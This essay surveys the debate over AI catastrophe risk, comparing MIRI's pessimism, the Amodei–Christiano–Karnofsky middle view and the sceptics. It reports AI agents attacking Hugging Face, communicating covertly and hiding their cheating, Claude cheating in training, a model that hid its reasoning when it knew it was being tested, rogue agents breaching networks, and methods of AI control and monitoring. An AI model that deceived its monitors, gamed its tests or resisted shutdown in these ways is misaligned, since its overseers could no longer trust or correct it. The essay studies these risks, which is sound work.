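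In a comment below the essay, a reader objects that the real disagreement is about how much of what developers learn from weaker AI will apply to stronger AI. Most of Yudkowsky's critics accept that there will be a first critical attempt, but they expect more of those lessons to apply than he does. Analogies can't settle how much. Space engineers sometimes fail after extensive testing and sometimes succeed, and Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years when it was lost. The argument that we can't retry after extinction is sound, and it is a reason to demand much better evidence of safety than for ordinary products, but it doesn't establish how likely the first critical attempt is to fail.

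### Competition and half measures

People who hold this view think competition between companies and countries makes every part of the problem worse. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for MIRI's technical governance team, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that racing leaves developers less room for caution, alignment research and noticing signs of danger. A company worried about a rival has less time to find out what goals its model has acquired, and more reason to train the most effective agent it can. Harms expects that kind of effectiveness to turn into ambition. If a safety method makes a model slower or less useful, competitors may never adopt it.

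Faster progress also gives developers less time to study their systems before they release much stronger ones. As economies come to depend on AI, shutting it down does more economic harm. And when companies publish models or spies steal them, more groups can try to build superintelligence. Barnett and Scher expect models to become very advanced before companies can protect them from state-backed thieves.

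For the same reasons, MIRI expects most partial measures to fail. If one cautious company stops, its competitors can continue. Regulation by the US and a few close allies would not bind other countries. Yudkowsky, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), concludes that only a global treaty restricting the specialised hardware used for frontier AI would change the outcome. He argued similarly in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (2023), calling on governments to track every graphics processor sold and be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

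MIRI does not think money would solve the problem quickly either. It doubts that the leaders of a crash programme on alignment could tell a sound proposal from a fatal one, because too few people have the expertise and many have reasons to exaggerate. Yudkowsky argues against building several superintelligences to police each other, because they could do better by cooperating at our expense and the arrangement would have to work the first time.

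On this view, a short delay would not be enough either. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, where slowing to 50 km/h would not remove the danger. How much a delay helps depends on how close the danger is and what researchers can learn in the meantime. An extra year would help a great deal if alignment were a year from being solved, but MIRI thinks the work could take several generations of researchers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, also expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that the United States would probably need an international agreement.

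Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe without a slowdown at 10% can still accept the argument about competition, which is that a company acting alone has limited influence and that racing makes accidents more likely. The much stronger claim that modest delays are nearly worthless depends on alignment being decades away. MIRI bases that estimate on its two decades of work and on the poor state of the field. This experience is relevant but hard for outsiders to check.

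### Objections to near certainty

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but argues that the book doesn't show it is almost inevitable. Its author thinks the book's arguments are compatible with any probability of takeover from 10% to 90%, because AI systems might help to align their successors.

In the more ambitious version of this hope, developers create AI about as capable as a human expert and trustworthy enough to be given any amount of power. According to the essay, this is possible because models that learn to follow instructions in one area often follow them in others. For example, training a model to answer questions in English can carry over to programming or to other languages. The essay also questions the comparison with evolution, since most people still want children of their own despite contraception. Developers could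 then run perhaps 10,000 copies of this AI at ten times human speed and have them work on alignment. Each generation would only have to align a slightly more capable one.

A less demanding version needs AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months. Developers would ask it to build a system they could trust with 24-month tasks, then repeat the process with longer tasks, so that trustworthiness would grow along with ability. The 12-month systems could supervise a more capable successor by pooling their work, or by testing it on forecasting questions that only they had the answers to.

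Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated this in their book, arguing that an AI would have to surpass humanity's geniuses to solve alignment, and that nobody could trust such an AI before solving alignment. The essay disputes the first claim, since many systems working on ordinary year-long projects might be enough. A commenter replies that Claude still cheats on one-hour programming tasks. Cheating on code is fairly easy to detect, but supervisors would have much more trouble telling whether a proposed change to an AI made it safer or merely better at avoiding oversight. Harms makes the related point that checking 90% of a security system does not make it 90% safe, because an adversary will look for the part left unchecked.

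This exchange greatly weakens the case for near certainty of catastrophe. MIRI gives good reasons why alignment research could be hard to check, but does not show that a large number of capable and mostly obedient systems could not do it. The optimistic route also has a gap, because it depends on the first generation of research systems being honest about the work that people find hardest to check. Neither side has shown how likely those systems are to be honest.

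Other critics focus on evolution. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task resembles breeding more than natural selection, because breeders choose the traits they want and can change course when the results disappoint. Harms agrees that intelligent designers help, but doubts that they will foresee the situations that matter. One such situation would be meeting a digital copy of a human mind that has edited itself to want only accounting work. Almost no training data prepares an AI to treat such a being well, just as nothing in our ancestors' lives prepared them for condoms. Breeding seems the closer analogy, and it makes failure look less inevitable. The barn example doesn't rely on evolution, but it shows only that a model's goals are uncertain, not that nearly all the likely ones are lethal.

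Harms' essay is a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who reviewed the book and estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. The blogger reached this figure by multiplying five probabilities: a 90% chance that people ever build AI capable of seizing power, a 30% chance that ordinary training then fails to align it, a 30% chance that better methods also fail, a 40% chance that nobody shuts the dangerous AI down in time, and an 80% chance that it can then defeat humanity. He considers even this risk appalling and encourages readers to take jobs in alignment.

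Harms thinks the calculation goes wrong in several places, apart from the general danger of multiplying stages. He argues that the blogger counts some methods twice, because the blogger's trust in better alignment techniques rests partly on more of the training already assumed to have failed. The blogger also relies on current models being friendly. Harms answers that some plainly haven't been, such as Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, and that the others may look safe because they are too weak to do serious harm. The 2.6% covers only misalignment, and the blogger separately puts the risk from misuse at 8%.

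The shutdown stage matters most for the no-slowdown risk because it assumes a slowdown. In this stage, a frightening incident leads the world to ban dangerous AI until researchers solve alignment. Without that ban, the blogger's numbers put the risk at 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 6.5%. Harms doubts that a scare would lead to a ban. The AI would have to do something alarming, and people would have to notice, organise, win a ban and maintain it. Even if each of these five steps had an 80% chance, all five would happen only about a third of the time. Governments might instead respond by taking over the research and racing each other.

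Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system. Their critics mostly accept that capable AI will pursue goals, that power is useful for most goals and that extinction allows no second attempt. The book gives reasons to think alignment is difficult, but it only asserts that current methods will almost certainly fail and that AI cannot provide enough help in time.

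Harms comes close to conceding this. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident because they have searched for solutions for years and found none, and Harms thinks a non-expert who becomes equally confident after reading one short book is making a mistake. Harms still thinks anyone who puts the chance of doom given superintelligence below 5% is overconfident or uninformed. Mowshowitz takes a position in between in *Book review if anyone builds it everyone dies*. He is less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares but thinks their claim is probably true, which is enough to make building superintelligence under current conditions look very unwise.

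### What follows for priorities

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 95% without a halt and 10% with one. Raising the chance of a halt by one percentage point would reduce the overall risk by 0.85 points. If the best efforts of safety teams could lower the 95% risk only to 94.9%, nearly all effort should go to obtaining a halt. This conclusion depends on safety work achieving little, as well as on the risk being high.

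MIRI sees some value in alignment research. Harms works on it every day, and sees a ban mainly as a way to give it time to catch up. Barnett and Scher accept that there is too little political support for an immediate halt. They first want governments to build an "off switch", the legal, technical and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work worldwide if they decide to. Governments would need to know where the advanced chips are, monitor how people use them and agree on who can order a shutdown. Someone who doubts the extinction argument might still want an off switch, because it would also help against terrorism and smaller AI accidents.

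Barnett and Scher compare a halt with three other scenarios. In a US national project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. Under light-touch regulation, private companies continue much as they do now. Under a threat of sabotage, rival powers keep AI development slow by threatening to disrupt each other's projects. In their ratings, "harmful lock-in" means a lasting bad outcome, such as a stable global dictatorship.

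| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | low | low | low | medium |
| US national project | high | low | high | high |
| Light-touch regulation | high | high | medium | medium |
| Threat of sabotage | medium | low | high | medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. The "high" ratings for loss of control follow largely from their view that alignment is very hard, so they aren't separate evidence for that view. Barnett and Scher also seem to assume that a halt would work when they rate its risks as low. A treaty that let secret projects continue could be much more dangerous. Still, the comparison shows that replacing company competition with a government race would leave the main danger in place and increase the risk of war.

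If there is no halt, Barnett and Scher advise making the remaining options "marginally safer". They want much stronger security around models, plans for responding to an AI emergency, and ways to reduce racing between countries. They say a national project should prepare safety research for AI systems to do once they are able, and decide in advance what evidence would show that its strategy had become too dangerous. Some of this work, such as preventing the spread of dangerous models, would also make a later halt easier. Lifland would pause AI research now and try very hard to reach a deal with China. In his view, the United States should resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and should then go as slowly as it could without losing.

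People who want a global pause disagree about how much of a backup plan to sacrifice for it. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) describes a backup plan in case the race continues. Companies that take alignment seriously would build up a lead, use it to do safety research with their most advanced AI, and release superintelligence only just before a less careful rival could. He objects to campaigners who want these companies to stop unilaterally and their worried employees to resign, with no plan for what happens if others keep racing. Such tactics could leave the careful companies behind, with weaker safety teams. This is a small loss to someone who thinks the backup plan would almost certainly fail, but a very large one to someone who gives it even a one-in-three chance of working.

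Mowshowitz replies in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop, and that public resignations obviously do raise the alarm. Irving (2026) thinks in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander overlooks a better kind of unilateral pause, in which a company stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if its competitors do not follow.

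## The case that the risk is serious but can be reduced without a slowdown

Many people who work closely with frontier AI put the risk without a slowdown between 5% and 50%. They accept much of MIRI's account of how an AI takeover could happen, but they don't think a takeover is close to inevitable. They expect a period in which AI systems are very useful but can't yet seize control, and they think what developers and governments do in that period will largely decide the outcome.

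Christiano has stated his conditions more clearly than most. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* in September 2026, he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These are overall estimates, so they allow for the chance of a slowdown. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". After a takeover, he said, anyone who wanted to stop the AI systems would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

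Christiano's coin flip is the closest he has come to giving a no-slowdown risk, but his estimate for that case would probably be lower. The coin flip assumes that developers take the easiest route as well as the fastest, and heavy spending on security and alignment is still possible without a slowdown. He hopes the real chance is much lower for a similar reason, though he thinks it stays exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

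Other estimates in this range come with fewer conditions. Amodei's 25% is the best known, and Hubinger's figure is over 10%. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, gave 25% in August, according to Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. Turner's estimate is this high even though Turner thinks technical alignment research is going better than expected.

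### A risk that no other industry would accept

In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) compares the AI companies to a firm selling microwave ovens with a 2–25% chance of destroying the human race. For comparison, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for a reactor is less than one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of operation, and such an accident need not kill anyone. Christiano's 15% over three years is about 5% a year, roughly 500 times the reactor benchmark, for an event that he thinks could kill most people.

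According to Smith, the companies carry on because each expects a less scrupulous rival to build superintelligence if it does not. He writes that few of their researchers want to abandon the technology, but many would like more time.

Several people who hold this view now want a slowdown. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wanted legislation to start with transparency, so that governments could see how serious the danger was before imposing burdensome rules. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he thought transparency was no longer enough and wanted companies to test frontier models the way manufacturers test aircraft. In September he called for pacing. Christiano goes further and would pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready for it, according to thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

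They may not get the slowdown they want. President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Unlike MIRI, this group thinks safety work could still cut the risk substantially without a slowdown. Christiano says that cutting it to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination.

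### Why Amodei doubts that catastrophe is the default

Amodei rejects the claim that training an AI on a wide variety of tasks will inevitably teach it to seek power. He thinks people who make this claim mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof. He has worked with AI systems for over a decade, and says simple theories about how training will generalise keep turning out to be wrong.

His main evidence is that current models do not behave as if they had a single overriding goal. A model first learns a wide range of humanlike characters from an enormous amount of human writing. Later training seems mostly to select among these characters rather than create a new goal. It can also teach a model how to go about a task, so the model need not choose its methods solely by what would achieve the result.

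Amodei worries more about a weaker claim, that models develop many kinds of strange behaviour, some of which will be persistent and coherent, and that some of this persistent behaviour will be destructive. The danger can be real even if nobody can predict which behaviour will cause it. For example, a model might conclude that humans deserve to die because of how they treat animals, or that it is playing a video game in which the aim is to eliminate every other player.

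Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects with some justification that Amodei misstates the pessimists' case. MIRI's example of the AI that paints a barn depends only on developers being unable to tell which preference a model has learned, and that could be just as hard to tell in a model with many preferences. Amodei's evidence also comes from systems much weaker than a superintelligence. Still, it comes from real models and counts against the claim that training must produce a power-seeker, though we can't infer from it whether the remaining risk is 5% or 50%.

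### Karnofsky's playbook

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, gave the fullest practical account of this view in 2023. He called it a playbook rather than a plan because he thought success did not require several specific things to go right, as it does when starting a company. He thought humanity had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the AI safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries, and that various efforts could each improve the odds independently. He added that this was no reason to relax.

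Karnofsky divided the problem into two phases. Developers first have to make AI systems of roughly human ability safe, which he thought might be trivial or extremely hard. Then somebody has to prevent less careful developers from releasing dangerous systems. If the careful developers have safe AI by that point, they can use it to do further alignment research, find evidence of danger and monitor others, so a small lead could grow into a large one. He recommended four kinds of work.

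| Work | What modest progress could do | What great success could do |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | make the first human-level systems safe, if that proves fairly easy | produce a cheap method that still works on far more capable AI |
| Standards and monitoring | get companies to invest more in safety, even under loose voluntary rules | become law, which the US and other governments enforce abroad |
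| Careful AI companies | fund safety research and set practices that rivals copy | win a lead of several months and spend it on automated safety research |
| Information security | make stealing a model slow and unreliable | perhaps contain some misaligned systems more capable than people |

Karnofsky recommended careful companies, but he called this the trickiest item on his list and the one that could do the most damage. He disclosed in making the recommendation that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic.

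Measures that each remove a small part of the risk can together remove most of it if they work independently. Suppose the risk without a slowdown is 25%, and each of the four kinds of work removes a fifth of the remaining risk. The risk then falls to 25% × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 10%. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on whether the measures are independent.

### Learning from early failures

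People in the middle of the range agree with MIRI that extinction allows no second try, but they expect many smaller failures first. Their main example is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. According to Christiano and Wiblin, it unfolded almost like an attempted takeover, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and were not trying to take over completely. The attack did little harm, but Amodei thinks an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe, and that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to hijack enough computers to control the whole internet.

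An incident like this gives researchers a real failure to study while they can still survive it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could barely act in the world or deceive anyone. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria.

Anthropic has one good example of finding a failure and fixing it. In an experiment with real training environments, its researchers told Claude not to cheat, but left it opportunities to do so. Claude cheated, and then began to misbehave in other ways. Amodei explains that it had concluded it was a bad person and took on the rest of that character. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the environments. Cheating no longer conflicted with being good, and the wider misbehaviour stopped.

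The repair was simple, but hardly anyone would have predicted the failure. Amodei thinks there are probably a vast number of such traps, some of which developers may discover too late. Repairs can also hide a problem. Christiano warns that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Amodei reports that a model behaved worse when Anthropic's researchers altered its internal beliefs so that it thought nobody was testing it. So if visible failures become rarer, the models may be safer or just better at recognising tests.

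Early failures also have to change what people do. The Hugging Face attack contributed to Amodei's change of mind and to OpenAI's temporary pause, but it has not yet produced a binding law. The argument from early failures is strongest for faults that are easy to see and fix, and much weaker for a system that waits to act until it can win.

### Using AI to do alignment research

Like the critics of MIRI who hope each generation of AI will help align the next, many people in this camp rely on AI to do most of the alignment work. Human alignment researchers are "too scarce and slow", in the words of *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

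Karnofsky expected this to work best where people had already done the early work. His favourite candidate was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because a huge number of researchers could work on it. Amodei says that researchers can now find tens of millions of features inside Claude that correspond to concepts people understand, and that they use such methods to look for signs of deception before releasing a model. Such inspection might reveal problems that never appear in tests.

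Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has worked on a way around Yudkowsky and Soares' objection that nobody could trust an AI with this work before solving alignment. In 2024 he and Ryan Greenblatt argued that companies should prepare to get useful work from AI systems that may be trying to subvert them, an approach known as AI control. A company assumes the worst about a model's motives, limits what it can access, and monitors what it does. Before relying on these safeguards, the company tests them by having people or other AI systems act as a hostile model and try to get past them.

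A model can pass that test without being aligned, so AI control makes the scheme much less circular. A monitor may well catch a model that tries to copy itself to another computer, but it is less likely to catch one that sabotages research with subtly bad ideas. Shlegeris and Greenblatt saw control as a way to stay safe and get useful work done until AI systems become vastly more capable than people. They did not expect it to hold after that.

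Christiano told BetaKit, in *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI systems to review one another. His organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is working on a theoretical backup in case current methods fail completely. He puts the backup's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

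Current systems may also be worse at safety research than at other work. In *AI #194*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks. One result about one model is weak evidence, but a lasting gap would be serious because automating research would then speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

### If progress is too fast for correction

Everything described so far takes time, and Christiano thinks there might be very little of it. In his September statement, he writes that OpenAI has predicted it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. He guesses it will take between several months and several years. After that, he thinks algorithms could improve more in six months than they have in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The stage in which AI is useful but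 still controllable could then last only months or even weeks.

His concern has grown since. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in November he raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds, while warning that the data deserved little confidence. He did so partly because he thought AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade. He asks what would happen if machine learning research took off in the same way. In the lecture covered by BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he conceded that this research is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power, but it also attracts much more money and attention.

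Karnofsky anticipated this objection. He thought that only months might separate human-level AI from far more capable systems, but that this might be enough time because AI would be doing alignment research at the same accelerated pace. This is a good reply, but it assumes that companies would assign a large share of their AI systems doing research to alignment while rivals used theirs to get ahead. Carlsmith adds that these systems need time too. If they need six weeks to make the next generation safe and a competitor builds it in four, working faster than any human won't be enough.

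Rapid progress also weakens the playbook's calculation, because it could make all four kinds of work fail together. If half of the original 25% risk comes from scenarios in which AI advances too fast for any of this work to help, the same measures would reduce the total to about 18% instead of 10%. Amodei sees a similar weakness in the idea that many AI systems could keep one another in check. Companies train their models in broadly similar ways, so the models might all go wrong in the same way.

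This seems to be the most serious objection to the view, and its supporters have not really answered it. Amodei and Christiano have responded mainly by asking for more time.

### If competition removes the safeguards

MIRI's warning that competitors may never adopt a costly safety method also applies to safeguards that companies already have. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. She also describes tests of Astra, a model that could tell about half the time that it was being tested and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

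Amodei answers that companies can also compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. He asks recruits who were attracted by one of Anthropic's safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. There is some public evidence that practices spread. Soon after Anthropic committed to embedded outside evaluators in September, Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them too.

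But using outside evaluators costs a company much less than holding back a model, so their spread is weak evidence that companies would copy a very expensive precaution. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic can lead this race only by staying near the frontier, which pushes its competitors to build superintelligence faster. Karnofsky offered a partial reply in 2023, arguing that most people advancing AI were not worried about extinction and would carry on whatever the worried ones did, so one more careful company might add little to the overall pace. That argument is less convincing now that Anthropic is one of the leaders.

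Even if competing companies don't slow down, they might still use safety measures that are easy to adopt. In January 2025 Shlegeris considered what roughly ten worried employees could do at a company that was in a hurry and whose leaders cared little about misalignment. He thought they could still reduce the risk somewhat with safeguards that used little computing power and did not get in their colleagues' way.

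Security is more likely to be adopted than most precautions, because companies have their own reasons to stop rivals stealing their work. Karnofsky thought imperfect protection would still be valuable if it delayed a theft by months, especially since a thief would also need many of the tools and procedures built around the model. Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that security at the leading companies is still too weak. He thinks that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, there is a good chance someone would steal the system or the techniques behind it. Better security would therefore help now, and slowing down later would have fewer drawbacks.

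Even Amodei does not think voluntary action is enough for more expensive safeguards. He wrote in January that competition would make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on the danger of losing control, and that legislation was the only solution. A law can require every company to meet the same security and testing standards without limiting how fast AI improves. It would remove much of the advantage of skimping on safeguards, at least for the companies it covers.

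## The case that the risk is close to zero

Some prominent scientists think almost none of this alarm is justified. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He has put the risk of extinction from AI below 0.01%, lower than the risk from an asteroid. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calls most scenarios of AI doom "preposterous".

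People reach such low estimates by different arguments. Some expected AI to stop improving before it became dangerous, but the progress of the last few years has made that argument much weaker. Other arguments would still apply if AI became far more capable than people.

### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

LeCun thinks people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with ambition. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that humans seek power because they evolved as social animals competing with one another, and that AI has no such history. Pinker mocks the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Readers discuss that line in the comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022).

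Those readers object that Pinker has misunderstood the other side. Instrumental convergence means that resources and survival are useful for almost any goal, so a system can seek them without lusting after them. As Clark explains in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, the system only has to pursue some goal competently. This reply rebuts the claim that a takeover needs a humanlike motive, but it doesn't show that real systems will pursue goals persistently enough to fight for them. Amodei also doubts that they will.

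The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* offers a philosophical version of LeCun and Pinker's argument. It holds that we can't predict what AI will do without knowing whether it really wants anything, and that much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case makes sense only if machines become conscious. The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this view, because the agents evidently didn't need volition to act as they did. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay, finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition, but describes them communicating secretly through message boards, breaking into outside databases and covering up their cheating.

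LeCun also has a proposal for making AI safe. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he describes a system that uses a learned model of the world to predict the results of its possible actions, and then chooses the actions with the lowest predicted cost. The cost of a predicted state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Developers hard-wire the intrinsic cost (IC), so the system cannot change it by learning. The system learns a second cost, TC. Developers could build guardrails into the IC, for example by assigning an extremely high cost to any action that injures a person. They would then be writing some of the system's objectives themselves, instead of hoping that training produces the right ones.

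A fixed objective can still leave something out. In an online debate with LeCun in 2019, Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stop anyone switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. LeCun replied that any competent builder would add terms to the objective to prevent such behaviour. That is a good answer for failures that people can foresee, or survive and correct. Another difficulty is that the fixed cost applies to predictions from a learned model. If that model fails to recognise a person, the guardrail won't protect them.

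A bigger problem, if development doesn't slow down, is that the leading companies aren't building LeCun's design. They are turning language models into agents, so his proposal is reassuring only if it replaces those agents before they become dangerous, or if they never do. LeCun, who has long thought language models are a dead end, predicted in 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT models were soon answering such questions correctly. He may still be right that language models learn less efficiently than animals and have a poor grasp of the physical world, but a system with both weaknesses can still be very good at hacking.

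### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later, saying that debates with an audience vote are a spectator sport. He set out his arguments in the open letter instead. Alexander answered soon after, and Pinker published a much longer rejoinder in November.

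Their central disagreement is about what intelligence is. In the letter, Pinker argues that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing superintelligence. He thinks of an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Hanania makes the related argument that additional intelligence brings diminishing returns. That argument led to his emails with Pinker, which he introduces in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*.

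Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that if the same process continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people. He says his argument needs nothing more philosophical than that. He adds that an AI's abilities tend to rise together, citing research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on a benchmark, whether it tests grammar or software engineering. He concedes that AI is better at some things than others, but says even its weakest skills should eventually pass human level if it keeps improving. He compares Pinker's argument to a 2017 joke paper, which argued that machines can never be larger than humans because size has several dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

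Alexander then turns to Pinker's record, starting with a 2022 email debate between the two about whether larger language models would keep getting smarter. Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Alexander and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson were more impressed by its abilities, as Aaronson recounts in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*. Marcus had noticed that models at the time could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then one more. Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures, but GPT-4 could answer the trophy question.

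In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI still failed to infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would improve exponentially. Alexander notes that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker accepts part of this criticism, admitting in his letter that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not expect companies to release products so recklessly, according to IT之家's Chinese report *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*.

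Alexander clearly wins the argument about whether AI can become generally more intelligent, and he is right that nobody has given a good reason for progress to stop just below human level. His examples are less effective against Pinker's claim that knowledge requires experiment. Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, so the Navier–Stokes solution is little evidence of how quickly an AI could find out whether a new pathogen spreads. If a superintelligence had to run slow experiments, people would have more time to notice what it was doing. But that delay would not guarantee safety, and an AI that tries to hack a computer or persuade a person finds out very quickly whether it has succeeded.

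Pinker often criticises the paperclip maximiser, Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that the story contradicts itself, because people clever enough to build a superintelligence would not give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine that clever would not misunderstand a simple instruction.

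The point about misunderstanding does not apply to MIRI's current argument, in which the AI understands what people want but has learned to prefer something else. The point about testing is stronger, and would be reassuring if developers were careful. Pinker now says AI companies have been more reckless than he expected, which ought to make him less confident that they would test a superintelligence properly before giving it power.

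The rejoinder, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote. In its worst ending, a superintelligence covers the prairies with factories, releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones to kill the survivors. Pinker sets this beside Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, from one in five to one in three. He dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points", a phrase quoted in Robbins (2026), *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*.

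Any scenario as detailed as this one is very unlikely to come true exactly as written, but extinction is more likely than that because it could happen in many other ways. Pinker made a better version of the objection when he complained that people worried about AI reach their conclusion by adding one dubious assumption to another, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). If a catastrophe required ten independent steps, each with even odds, its probability would be only about 0.1%. But the steps in a takeover are unlikely to be independent. For example, an AI able to escape its developers' computers would probably also be better than average at avoiding detection afterwards.

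The joke about decimal points is fair as a comment on precision, but it doesn't support a low estimate. If Alexander can't know that the risk is 25%, it is hard to see how Pinker can know that it is negligible.

Pinker and Alexander agree more about policy than about the probability of extinction. Robbins notes that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. Alexander also favours an international agreement to slow development. Pinker worries about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled agents, and thinks the answer is careful safety engineering with independent oversight, legal accountability and human control.

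### Slow adoption and human control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their optimism on how organisations adopt technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because they first had to reorganise their buildings and production. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. An AI system would have to work reliably in minor roles before anyone gave it an important one, and its operators could restrict its access, monitor it and keep the ability to shut it down.

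They don't estimate the probability of extinction, and argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. But if they are right about adoption and control, a takeover should be very unlikely. AI's limited effect on growth and employment so far fits their account.

This argument leaves out the AI companies themselves. A company can use a new model in its own research immediately, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it, so recursive self-improvement could happen while the rest of the economy was still running trials. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a goal OpenAI had set them in a test. The institutions that are supposed to keep AI under control also did badly in 2026. Agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google went rogue and broke into hundreds of company and government networks in the United States and Australia, according to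 Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, which exists to guard against such threats, accidentally launched an attack while testing a model, as Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports.

The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) cites follow-up analyses that attributed these incidents mostly to poor oversight and engineering, which companies could fix with known methods such as isolated test environments and continuous monitoring. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) takes an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal as proof that the real danger is ordinary security failure, and thinks the companies' fixation on a coming machine god is making that danger worse.

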